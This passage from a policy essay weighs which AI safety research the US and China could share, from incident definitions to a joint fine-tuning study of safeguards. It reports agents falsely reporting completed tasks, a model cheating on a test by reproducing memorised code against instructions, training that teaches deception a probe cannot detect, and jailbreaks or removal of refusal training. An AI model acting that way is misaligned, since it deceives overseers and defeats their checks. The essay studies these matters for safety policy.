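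The Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities that scientists from the United States, China and other countries drew up in 2025. It describes certain work on verification, risk standards and risk evaluation as an area of mutual interest, because the work lowers a shared danger without giving competitors much advantage over each other. Knight and Singer point to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but follow common safety standards. The comparison fits AI less well, because a crash that frightens passengers hurts both manufacturers, whereas an American developer might gain customers if a Chinese model failed badly.

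Gene editing is a better example of how a rule can spread without shared research. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, revealed in 2018 that he had secretly edited the genes of twins to try to protect them from HIV. The Chinese government at first praised him, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that parents pass to their children and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer think many of China's rules now match those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. China could adopt these rules without anyone teaching its scientists to edit genes better. But the change followed a scandal, and a warning about an accident that has not yet happened might have less effect.

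Incident definitions are hard to agree on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo says a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in fits Triolo's description but may not fit Chan's. If one government had adopted Triolo's definition and the other Chan's, they might have disagreed about whether the break-in required a warning.

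A definition reveals almost nothing about either side's AI, but a warning based on it could reveal more. If one government reported that an agent had escaped from a test, the other would learn roughly how capable the agent was and perhaps which safeguard had failed. The two sides would also have to agree on how much detail a warning should include. Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

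Liu Chong, who directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), proposed a common language for AI risk in late September 2026. The South Korean news agency Newspim, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes CICIR as linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Liu says the US and China need common answers to questions such as how much independent action makes a system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should slow or stop a training run. He says this does not require them to share core technology or model parameters, or to adopt the same industrial policy.

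Some of these questions would reveal more than others. The two governments could define an incident without discussing any particular model. But to agree on when to stop a training run, they would almost certainly have to discuss which test results should stop it, and that might show how close their own models were to the limit. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed, so he would be asking more of the Americans than his assurance about parameters suggests.

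He also prefers a system that adjusts to changing risks over fixed red lines, which both RAND and Guest and Williams consider suitable for discussion. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also recommends finding a way to define urgent safety concerns, but would combine this with sharing AI research.

Chinese and American experts have already done some of the work of defining AI terms. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Separate reports help each side understand what the other means by a term, even if they never agree on a definition.

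Another danger is that one country may write protocols to suit its own industry. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say that in practice this lets Chinese organisations justify imposing the standards of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on foreign companies in China. They add that Chinese organisations largely pushed those standards through and benefit from them. They consider such misuse the exception.

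Something similar could happen with AI safety. No open-weight developer could obey a seemingly neutral rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, and most Chinese models are open-weight. A Chinese proposal might count political obedience as safety. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, warns against dividing technical and safety standards between rival camps and using them as weapons. A biased standard could do harm, but it isn't capability leakage, and a government that notices the bias can refuse to sign.

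### Checking each other's claims

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or its computing. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is a form of evaluation, but checking whether it used a dataset it named is verification. The checkers can therefore limit themselves to facts both sides have agreed to disclose.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used would similarly reveal little about how to train a better model.

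Limiting what an inspector sees in a data centre is harder. Someone who came to count chips might also notice the security systems and weaknesses in the hardware. Engineers who design a device to monitor a chip may need to know the chip in detail. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge both problems and mention proposals for devices that do not depend on a particular chip, but the technology is at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering. Their favourable judgement is therefore more convincing for research on methods than for actual inspections.

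Formal verification could also reveal more than the partners intended. It uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, and the proof might uncover properties the developer did not know about. Existing methods cannot verify language models, so this is a distant concern.

Joint work probably adds more to verification than to most other topics. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device that Americans designed alone, and they might still suspect it after reading the published design. Both sides could more easily trust a device that their own engineers had helped to build. But the two governments have not yet agreed on any limit on computing that such a device could check.

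Methods for identifying AI-generated content involve fewer secrets. Zhang Rui, a commentator for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, thinks the two countries could make some of their standards compatible, including those for watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated material. A shared watermark standard would help trace fakes, but it would not help with an AI agent that escaped control.

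### Alignment and interpretability

Guest and Williams are less wary of technical subjects than RAND is. They would let American and Chinese experts share safety methods that add little capability, such as those for keeping AI systems safe when they interact, preventing systems from seeking too much influence, and detecting potentially hazardous behaviour. Their assessment covers only what participants might reveal while discussing the agenda, not the risk that attending a meeting exposes them to spies.

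Their list dates from May 2024, and the first example now looks less safe to share. Companies increasingly use several agents together, and a method that stops agents from interfering with each other might also help them work together better. A warning system for hazardous behaviour is less likely to make an agent more skilled. RAND's caution is still partly justified, because side effects are hard to predict. The researchers who described induction heads, for example, were not trying to make models cheaper.

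Alignment training is lower in the table than interpretability because it changes a model's behaviour directly, and a better-behaved model often does better work. But whether the findings would be published anyway may matter more than this difference. If two universities study a known training method on an open-weight model and publish within months, a Chinese developer gains little more than early access to the results. It could learn more from an American company that explained how it had tuned the method for an unreleased model, because the company would never have published those details.

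Knight and Singer would share tools that work outside the model, such as content filters, limits on what an agent can do and restrictions on who can use it. They would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, because that might reveal proprietary methods. The exclusion makes sense for a secret model, but for an open-weight model, which anyone can already study, it rules out useful research and protects very little.

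Zhang Rui instead proposes sorting research into three levels. Governments would strictly control military work and the most advanced technologies, review projects that have both strategic and public value, and leave basic science and safety research more open. But "safety research" includes both a study of deception in a public model and a realistic test of hacking ability, so someone would still have to check what each project reveals.

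### Good tests and dangerous ones

Research on how to test models reliably is among the safest to share. Suppose a model saw 30 of a test's 100 questions during training and answers all of them correctly. If it gets half of the other 70 right, it scores 65%, although its real ability is closer to 50%. A method for detecting this problem would help each country interpret the other's results, and it would not make any model better. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on such problems and on the theory of evaluation. They also think global cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in several languages.

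Elicitation is more sensitive because a technique that improves a model's performance on a test may also improve its performance in ordinary use. Tests of hacking or biological ability also contain dangerous knowledge, and testers in a joint exercise may need special access to the model.

Knight and Singer's general rule is to share methods for finding risks but not the specifics of the risks found. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, how to use language models in place of human attackers, and how to test agents that browse the web. Each country would keep the tactics that worked to itself.

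The rule needs a separate exclusion for elicitation, which Knight and Singer add because elicitation is a way of looking for risks. A finding may also be urgent for a government but of little use to a developer. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that a popular open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen, Americans would want to know at once, even if the laboratory kept the details secret. Guest and Williams would also share technical details for one kind of test, which measures abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. Neither country wants its own AI to have these abilities, although a hacker might find some of them useful.

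The topics that diplomats consider realistic are not always the ones with the lowest risk of leaking capabilities. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on unofficial AI dialogues. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so their views may not represent those of experts in general.

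The software project would do badly on the five questions. A newly found vulnerability is useful to attackers until someone fixes it, and each side would learn how good the other's models were at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai has said that its future findings will go through Chinese state databases. The two governments might do better to agree on how quickly each should warn a program's developers, which would not require a joint search for vulnerabilities.

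### Protecting weights and sharing computers

Both governments want to keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but each may also want its own spies to be able to steal the other's models. Better protection for Chinese weights would keep out both terrorists and American intelligence, so American officials might reasonably hesitate to help. This concern hardly applies to models that are already open-weight.

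Bucknall and colleagues would share only general standards. These could cover cryptographic methods, tamper-resistant devices for protecting models, and ways for an outsider to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a developer's security is adequate. Countries have long agreed on cryptographic standards while keeping their own implementations secure. The partners would have to avoid discussing the weaknesses of any system in use.

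Shared computing facilities are last in the table because the partner can't use them without access. A joint cluster would let academics study models that are too large for most university computers, but a partner could use the same chips to train a model for hacking. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared system would make a rival's progress towards dangerous capabilities easier to detect. That may be true of work on the shared machines, but a partner could do any work it wanted to hide on its own computers.

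A joint cluster would also be expensive and slow to build. ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. If Chinese companies could use a large cluster remotely, its suppliers might need a licence under the November 2026 export rule.

Software is a much easier kind of infrastructure to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are programs for testing AI models, and an international network of safety institutes has used both in a pilot exercise. Such programs can be shared without secret test questions or a secret model. A laboratory could inspect the code before installing it, although a careful reader might still miss a backdoor.

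### A biological test without the questions

One possible topic for joint research is whether AI helps people make dangerous biological agents. Bessent has suggested discussing the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In Kimmel's poll, threats involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or explosives ranked among the top topics for combined feasibility and value, though the former officials did not give them a better than even chance of progress.

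Researchers could not safely share or publish a complete test, because it might contain knowledge about pathogens and techniques for getting a model to help. Knight and Singer suggest discussing how to run the test instead. In what they call a wet-lab proxy study, people with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, where a harmless experiment can stand in for a dangerous one. Researchers measure whether those with an AI model work faster or more accurately than they could with published literature alone.

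Much of the study design involves no sensitive biology. Suppose 20% of participants succeed with the literature alone, and the researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 35%. They would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 in each group, they would expect four successes without AI and seven with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. American and Chinese researchers could agree on and publish the number of participants, the definition of success and the safety rules. Each country would then choose its own tasks and test its own models.

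The two sets of results might be hard to compare. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points in the American study but doesn't change it in the Chinese one. The Chinese model may be less capable, the Chinese tasks may be unsuitable, or the Chinese team may be worse at elicitation, which the two sides have agreed not to discuss. The teams could rule out some explanations by first running the same harmless task with the same open-weight model and ordinary prompts. If their results still differed by more than chance would explain, they could compare how each team had run the study.

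Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone who wants to develop it. This risk seems small if the two sides share only a study design, because a state laboratory with its own biologists could probably design a test without American help. The risk would be larger if they also shared the test's tasks, because a developer could use them to compare versions of a model.

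American funding rules may be the greater obstacle. Under the life-science policy of July 2026, the US government might be unable to fund a joint laboratory study with a Chinese institute. Agreeing on a design and then running separate studies seems more realistic.

### A deception detector that could also guide training

An American and a Chinese university could jointly develop a probe that detects deception in an open-weight model, which both countries have a reason to want. China's latest AI safety framework warns of such deception and asks developers to validate safety during training, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

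A developer could also use the probe to train a more capable agent. Suppose an agent reports that it has completed 1,000 tasks, but 200 of the reports are false and nobody has time to check them. If the developer rewards every reported success, a fifth of the rewards go to pretending. If the probe flags 90% of the false reports and 5% of the true ones, and the developer discards everything flagged, 760 true reports and 20 false ones remain. The share of false reports falls from 20% to about 2.6%, and training on the remaining examples would probably make the agent better at its work as well as more honest.

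The safety benefit might not last. The 20 remaining false reports are the ones the probe missed, so training on them rewards deception that the probe cannot detect. After several rounds of training, the developer could have a more useful agent but a much less reliable probe.

The project does badly on only one of the five questions, the one about performance. The universities don't need unreleased models, state secrets or access to each other's systems, and they can publish everything. The existing proposals still lead to different decisions about the project. RAND would probably advise caution, since it uses interpretability as an example of safety research that later helped improve capabilities. Knight and Singer would exclude the project because it studies a model's inner workings. Guest and Williams would probably accept it because the probe detects hazardous behaviour.

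Sharing seems justified here, mainly because the American university would probably publish a similar probe even without a Chinese partner. The joint project might save a Chinese developer some time, but most of what the developer learned would soon be public anyway. The universities could also measure how much filtering improves an agent and when the probe stops working. Developers need to know when it fails, because otherwise they may keep trusting it after training has made it unreliable.

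The case for sharing is much weaker if the American partner is a company that already uses such a probe to train its best agents. The company may know how often to rebuild the probe and how much training the agent can take before it learns to evade detection. A rival could need months of expensive experiments to find this out. The company could warn others that agents can learn to evade the probe without explaining how it gets good results from its own version.

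## Open-weight models and other ways to limit exposure

The two universities building a deception probe could share almost everything because the model they studied was already public. Many other joint projects could use a public model too, and doing so has fewer drawbacks than most other ways of limiting exposure. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards.

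### Why open-weight models suit joint work

If both teams have already downloaded the same open-weight model, neither has to show the other a proprietary system. Each can run the model on its own computers, so nobody needs an account on a foreign network. The teams exchange only code, results and conversation. US export controls mostly don't cover published weights.

The teams can confirm that they have the same model by computing a checksum, a short string of characters that would almost certainly differ if even one parameter did. They can then repeat each other's experiments and should get nearly the same results. This is harder with a closed model, because its developer can change it or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Some research also needs the weights themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on them for part of its own safety work,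 according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Other countries can check the results too. Z.ai launched its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and within about three months CAISI, Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and the research organisation Epoch AI had all tested its hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). None of these testers needed Z.ai's permission. A Chinese scientist who distrusts them because Japan is an American ally and Anthropic is a competitor can run the model himself.

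The UK and US governments have already tested a Chinese model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the evaluation and was published before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. A Chinese institute could join a similar test of a model whose weights were already public, without anyone having to send it the model.

### Two studies that a mixed team could have done

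Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and it can damage the model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In early 2025, a group that included Nathan Labenz fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Because GPT-4o is closed, the group could train it through OpenAI's service but could not inspect its internal workings. The same training had a weaker effect on an open-weight Qwen model.

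In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a version of the effect that is easier to study by fine-tuning Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, but more than 99% were still coherent, so the training had not simply broken the models. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Any university in either country could repeat this work. The results would help developers that let customers fine-tune their models, but would give a rival little help in building better ones.

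The other study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tested a safeguard meant to survive tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned these filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of this text, and matched the unfiltered ones on other subjects. Safeguards that developers add after training were more than ten times weaker by this standard.

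However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also helps only developers who are about to train a new model.

Neither study was a US–China project, but a mixed team could have done either one without seeing any company's private systems.

### How far open models lag

Estimates from 2026 put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured general capability with an index that combines many tests. CAISI measured it for a single model, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. The other estimates cover only hacking. They come from AISI, a later CAISI assessment described in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

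| Date | Estimate by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

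AISI's estimate is a range partly because the gap varied by type of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that had come out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the long attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

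On 17 September, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, the latest US government evaluation of a Chinese open model. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks. In July, it had said much the same about GLM-5.2, but judged that model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

CAISI and Epoch disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 is, and the reason may be how they compare it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. A tester who thinks GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos will report a lag of about four months, while one who thinks it falls short will match it to an older model and report a longer lag. The two models were close in Anthropic's own tests, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. But a lag of a few months can still mean a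 large difference in what a model can do. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 complex attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

With a lag this short, safety research on open models is still fairly relevant to closed ones, but the time the research takes adds to the lag. If a six-month joint study starts with an open model four to seven months behind the newest closed ones, that model will be 10 to 13 months behind when the results appear. The delay matters little for a basic question, such as whether fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but much more for a dangerous ability that only the newest closed models have.

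A shorter lag would make the research more relevant, and would also leave less of an American lead to lose.

### What an open model cannot tell you

Results from open models may not apply to closed models, even equally capable ones. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, block suspicious requests with separate programs and ban accounts. Someone running an open model on their own computer can avoid all of this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Even so, researchers would probably learn little about Claude's safeguards from a joint study of GLM-5.3's.

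Open models mostly depend on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals without reversing it, just by asking again. Irregular's testers reported no refusals from GLM-5.3. Safety research on such models can therefore protect ordinary users from accidents, but it will not stop a determined attacker unless someone finds safeguards that are hard to remove.

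The American government could respond by pressing China to release fewer open models. MacCarthy and Schonander think doing so in safety talks would be a mistake, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and because Washington encourages open models at home. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open ones.

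Methods and research directions can still leak from a project that uses only public models. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't try hard to bring out their best performance. If a joint team tried hard to do so, both sides would learn how to get more out of a model that anyone can download, and the technique might work on their private models too. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. That work depended mostly on skill in using a model, which a partner could pick up in conversation.

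Better safety could also make a rival's models more attractive. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, May 2026) cited an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. If joint research fixed such weaknesses, customers would have one less reason to choose American models.

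The commercial loss may be small, because many people choose Chinese models for their price. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with an older Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. People who would use DeepSeek anyway would be safer, as would anyone their mistakes could harm. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems during the July break-in.

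A Chinese developer might make the opposite complaint, that joint research helps American companies find faults in Chinese products while the American companies' best models stay closed. Including an American open model in each project would partly address this complaint.

### AI safety in parallel

In Sheehan's version of parallel work, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. They would discuss threats and testing in official talks, or in unofficial ones when the subject is less sensitive. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. If Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, he would have the US leave the talks.

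This arrangement prevents leaks that depend on access, since neither side logs in to the other's computers. It also prevents most transfer of tacit knowledge, but research directions can still leak. Sheehan's case for the talks partly depends on this. He says that neither side should simply believe the other's promises, but that a conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on it. An American who can judge that can probably also guess what the Chinese team has tried.

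The main drawback of parallel work is that neither side can check what the other tells it. A delegation could describe excellent tests that its developers never run. The two sides could reduce this problem by also running their tests on the same open model and publishing the results, which would at least show that each knew how to do the tests. Parallel work also does little to teach methods that people can only learn by practising together, the problem Jeffrey Ding found with advanced nuclear locks. Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough if the technology changes quickly.

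Some of the most useful exchanges might be about regulation rather than AI research. China requires developers to register and test many models, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how its regulators run this system without copying its censorship. Kimmel suggests that a working group start with easy information sharing before moving to closer technical cooperation, which would make parallel work a first stage.

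### A host in a third country

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists shared an institute outside both countries. In 1972, scientific organisations from 12 countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, where researchers from East and West worked on subjects such as energy and the environment. Politics still affected the institute despite its neutral location. The Reagan administration ended US government support in the early 1980s, though an American academy kept up the membership.

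For AI, the host might be a university or safety institute in Singapore. The country already publishes AI testing software and brought American and Chinese scientists together to write the Singapore Consensus. The host could run the shared computers and keep a copy of every experiment's log. Neither team would enter the other's network or be able to withhold the records after an accident, as the Wuhan institute did. Researchers whom Beijing has told to avoid the United States might also be able to attend.

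Researchers can reveal sensitive information in conversation as easily in Singapore as in California. In a third country, the host's staff would also see the work, so more people could pass it on, and other countries' intelligence services might take an interest in the site. US export rules would still apply to any unpublished American technology that a researcher brought. The host would also need money, computers and staff whom both governments trusted, which seems excessive for a study that two universities could do on a downloaded model. A third country makes more sense when the partners need somewhere to keep shared material, such as logs or a private set of test questions.

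### Publishing from the start

If the partners promise at the outset to publish their results, code and failed experiments, each gains only a head start and any know-how left out of what they publish. Frequent publication can shorten the head start. If a project produces results steadily for a year and publishes them all at the end, the partners will have known each result for an average of six months before outsiders can read it. Publishing every three months cuts that average to six weeks.

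The promise also keeps most of the project outside export controls. It makes private inputs awkward to use, because the researchers would have to explain them in the paper.

But everyone else gets the results too, including criminals and governments that neither partner wants to help. The promise therefore rules out projects whose main result would be dangerous, such as a better way of getting a model to attack computers. Academics may also dislike publishing unfinished work, because another group could use it to finish first.

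### Tests that hide the questions or the model

Sometimes neither side can publish what it brings. A developer wants to keep its weights secret, and a tester wants to keep the questions secret. In principle, they can run the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. It would work roughly like this:

1. Both sides read the program that will run the test and agree on what it may report, for example a single score.
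2. The enclave produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so that both can confirm it is the one they approved.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, reports the score and deletes everything else.

The American government is exploring ways to study data without seeing it. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose.

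An enclave protects the weights and the questions, but the score can leak information. A developer that can run the test as often as it likes can work out every answer by changing one at a time and seeing whether the score rises. The partners can prevent this by allowing only one or two runs for each model and rounding the score.

A more serious drawback is that the tester can't see what the model did. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce certain code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers that way. Irregular warned that a test that records only whether the model succeeded could miss such cheating. The tester can catch it if the program also reports the model's full answers, but those answers will reveal much more about the model.

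Both sides must also trust the chip. American companies design most of the suitable ones, and Chinese officials have reason to wonder whether the US government can access the data inside. Someone with physical control of the machine may also be able to access it, so an American frontier developer would probably hesitate to put its best weights in an enclave in Shanghai. Open-weight models avoid half of the problem, because only the test questions are secret and the tester can run the model on its own computers.

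### A joint study of safeguards after fine-tuning

Suppose an American and a Chinese university want to know how much fine-tuning it takes to remove an open model's safeguards. They choose a mid-sized Qwen model and gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The project does well on the five questions for sorting research topics, except that the attacks it tests could be misused.

Each university provides four researchers, none of whom works on training frontier models. Each side pays for its own people and computers, so no money crosses the border. If the Chinese university is on one of the US government's lists, the American side will probably need private money because of NSF's planned ban. A statistician at a university in Singapore keeps a copy of the logs and has no other role.

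The teams use beekeeping as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They give each model one of three safeguards: ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to decline to discuss bees; refusal training that also rehearses attacks; or unlearning, which tries to erase what the model knows about the subject. They then fine-tune the protected models on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples. In half of the cases the examples are about beekeeping, as in a deliberate attack, and in the rest they are ordinary customer-service conversations, which might weaken a safeguard by accident.

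The study needs 240 training runs to cover two models, three safeguards, four amounts of data and two kinds of data, with five repetitions of each combination. Each team does 120 runs and then repeats 12 of the other's. After each run, the model answers 200 new questions about beekeeping. If it gets half of them right, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a safeguard that fails from one that mostly holds. The teams write all the training examples themselves, so they don't need anyone's private conversations, and the worst outcome is a model that will discuss beekeeping again.

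Beekeeping may be a poor stand-in for weapons. A model's training data probably contains much more about bees than about pathogens, and its developer has trained it harder to refuse questions about pathogens. Each country could therefore run a few secret tests on a dangerous subject and tell the other only whether the three safeguards ranked in the same order as they did for beekeeping.

Before a paper is released, two people from each country who did not take part in the project have 30 days to review the draft. They consider whether it makes removing a real safeguard much easier than published methods already do, and whether anything in it made the models better at ordinary work. To answer the second question, the teams test every model on general tasks before and after each change. The reviewers can only advise, because a right to block publication could make the project lose its exemption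 from export controls. If they object to the details of an attack, the authors can report how well it worked and leave out the exact settings, though US export rules might then cover the withheld settings.

**Conditions for stopping.** The teams write these down before the first run, with the exact measurement, so that they don't end up arguing about definitions as NIH and EcoHealth did. They stop if:

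- a fine-tuned model scores more than five percentage points above the original on a fixed public set of 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and hacking, with one attempt at each question
- anyone brings in code, data or advice that comes from an unreleased model
- either team's logs fail to reach Singapore for seven days.

Because the teams are checking 240 models, one may well cross the five-point threshold by chance, so they repeat that test with new questions before stopping. If they stop for either of the other two reasons, they can restart only if both universities agree on what went wrong.

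Some leakage would remain. The researchers would learn each other's tricks for fine-tuning large models cheaply, and the Americans might guess from the speed of the Chinese runs how many chips the university has. Developers in both countries fine-tune models every day, so this probably wouldn't save either of them much time. In return, developers could learn from the study which safeguards, if any, they can rely on once the weights are public. If all three fail after 100 examples, a developer should assume that anything its model can do is available to anyone who downloads it.
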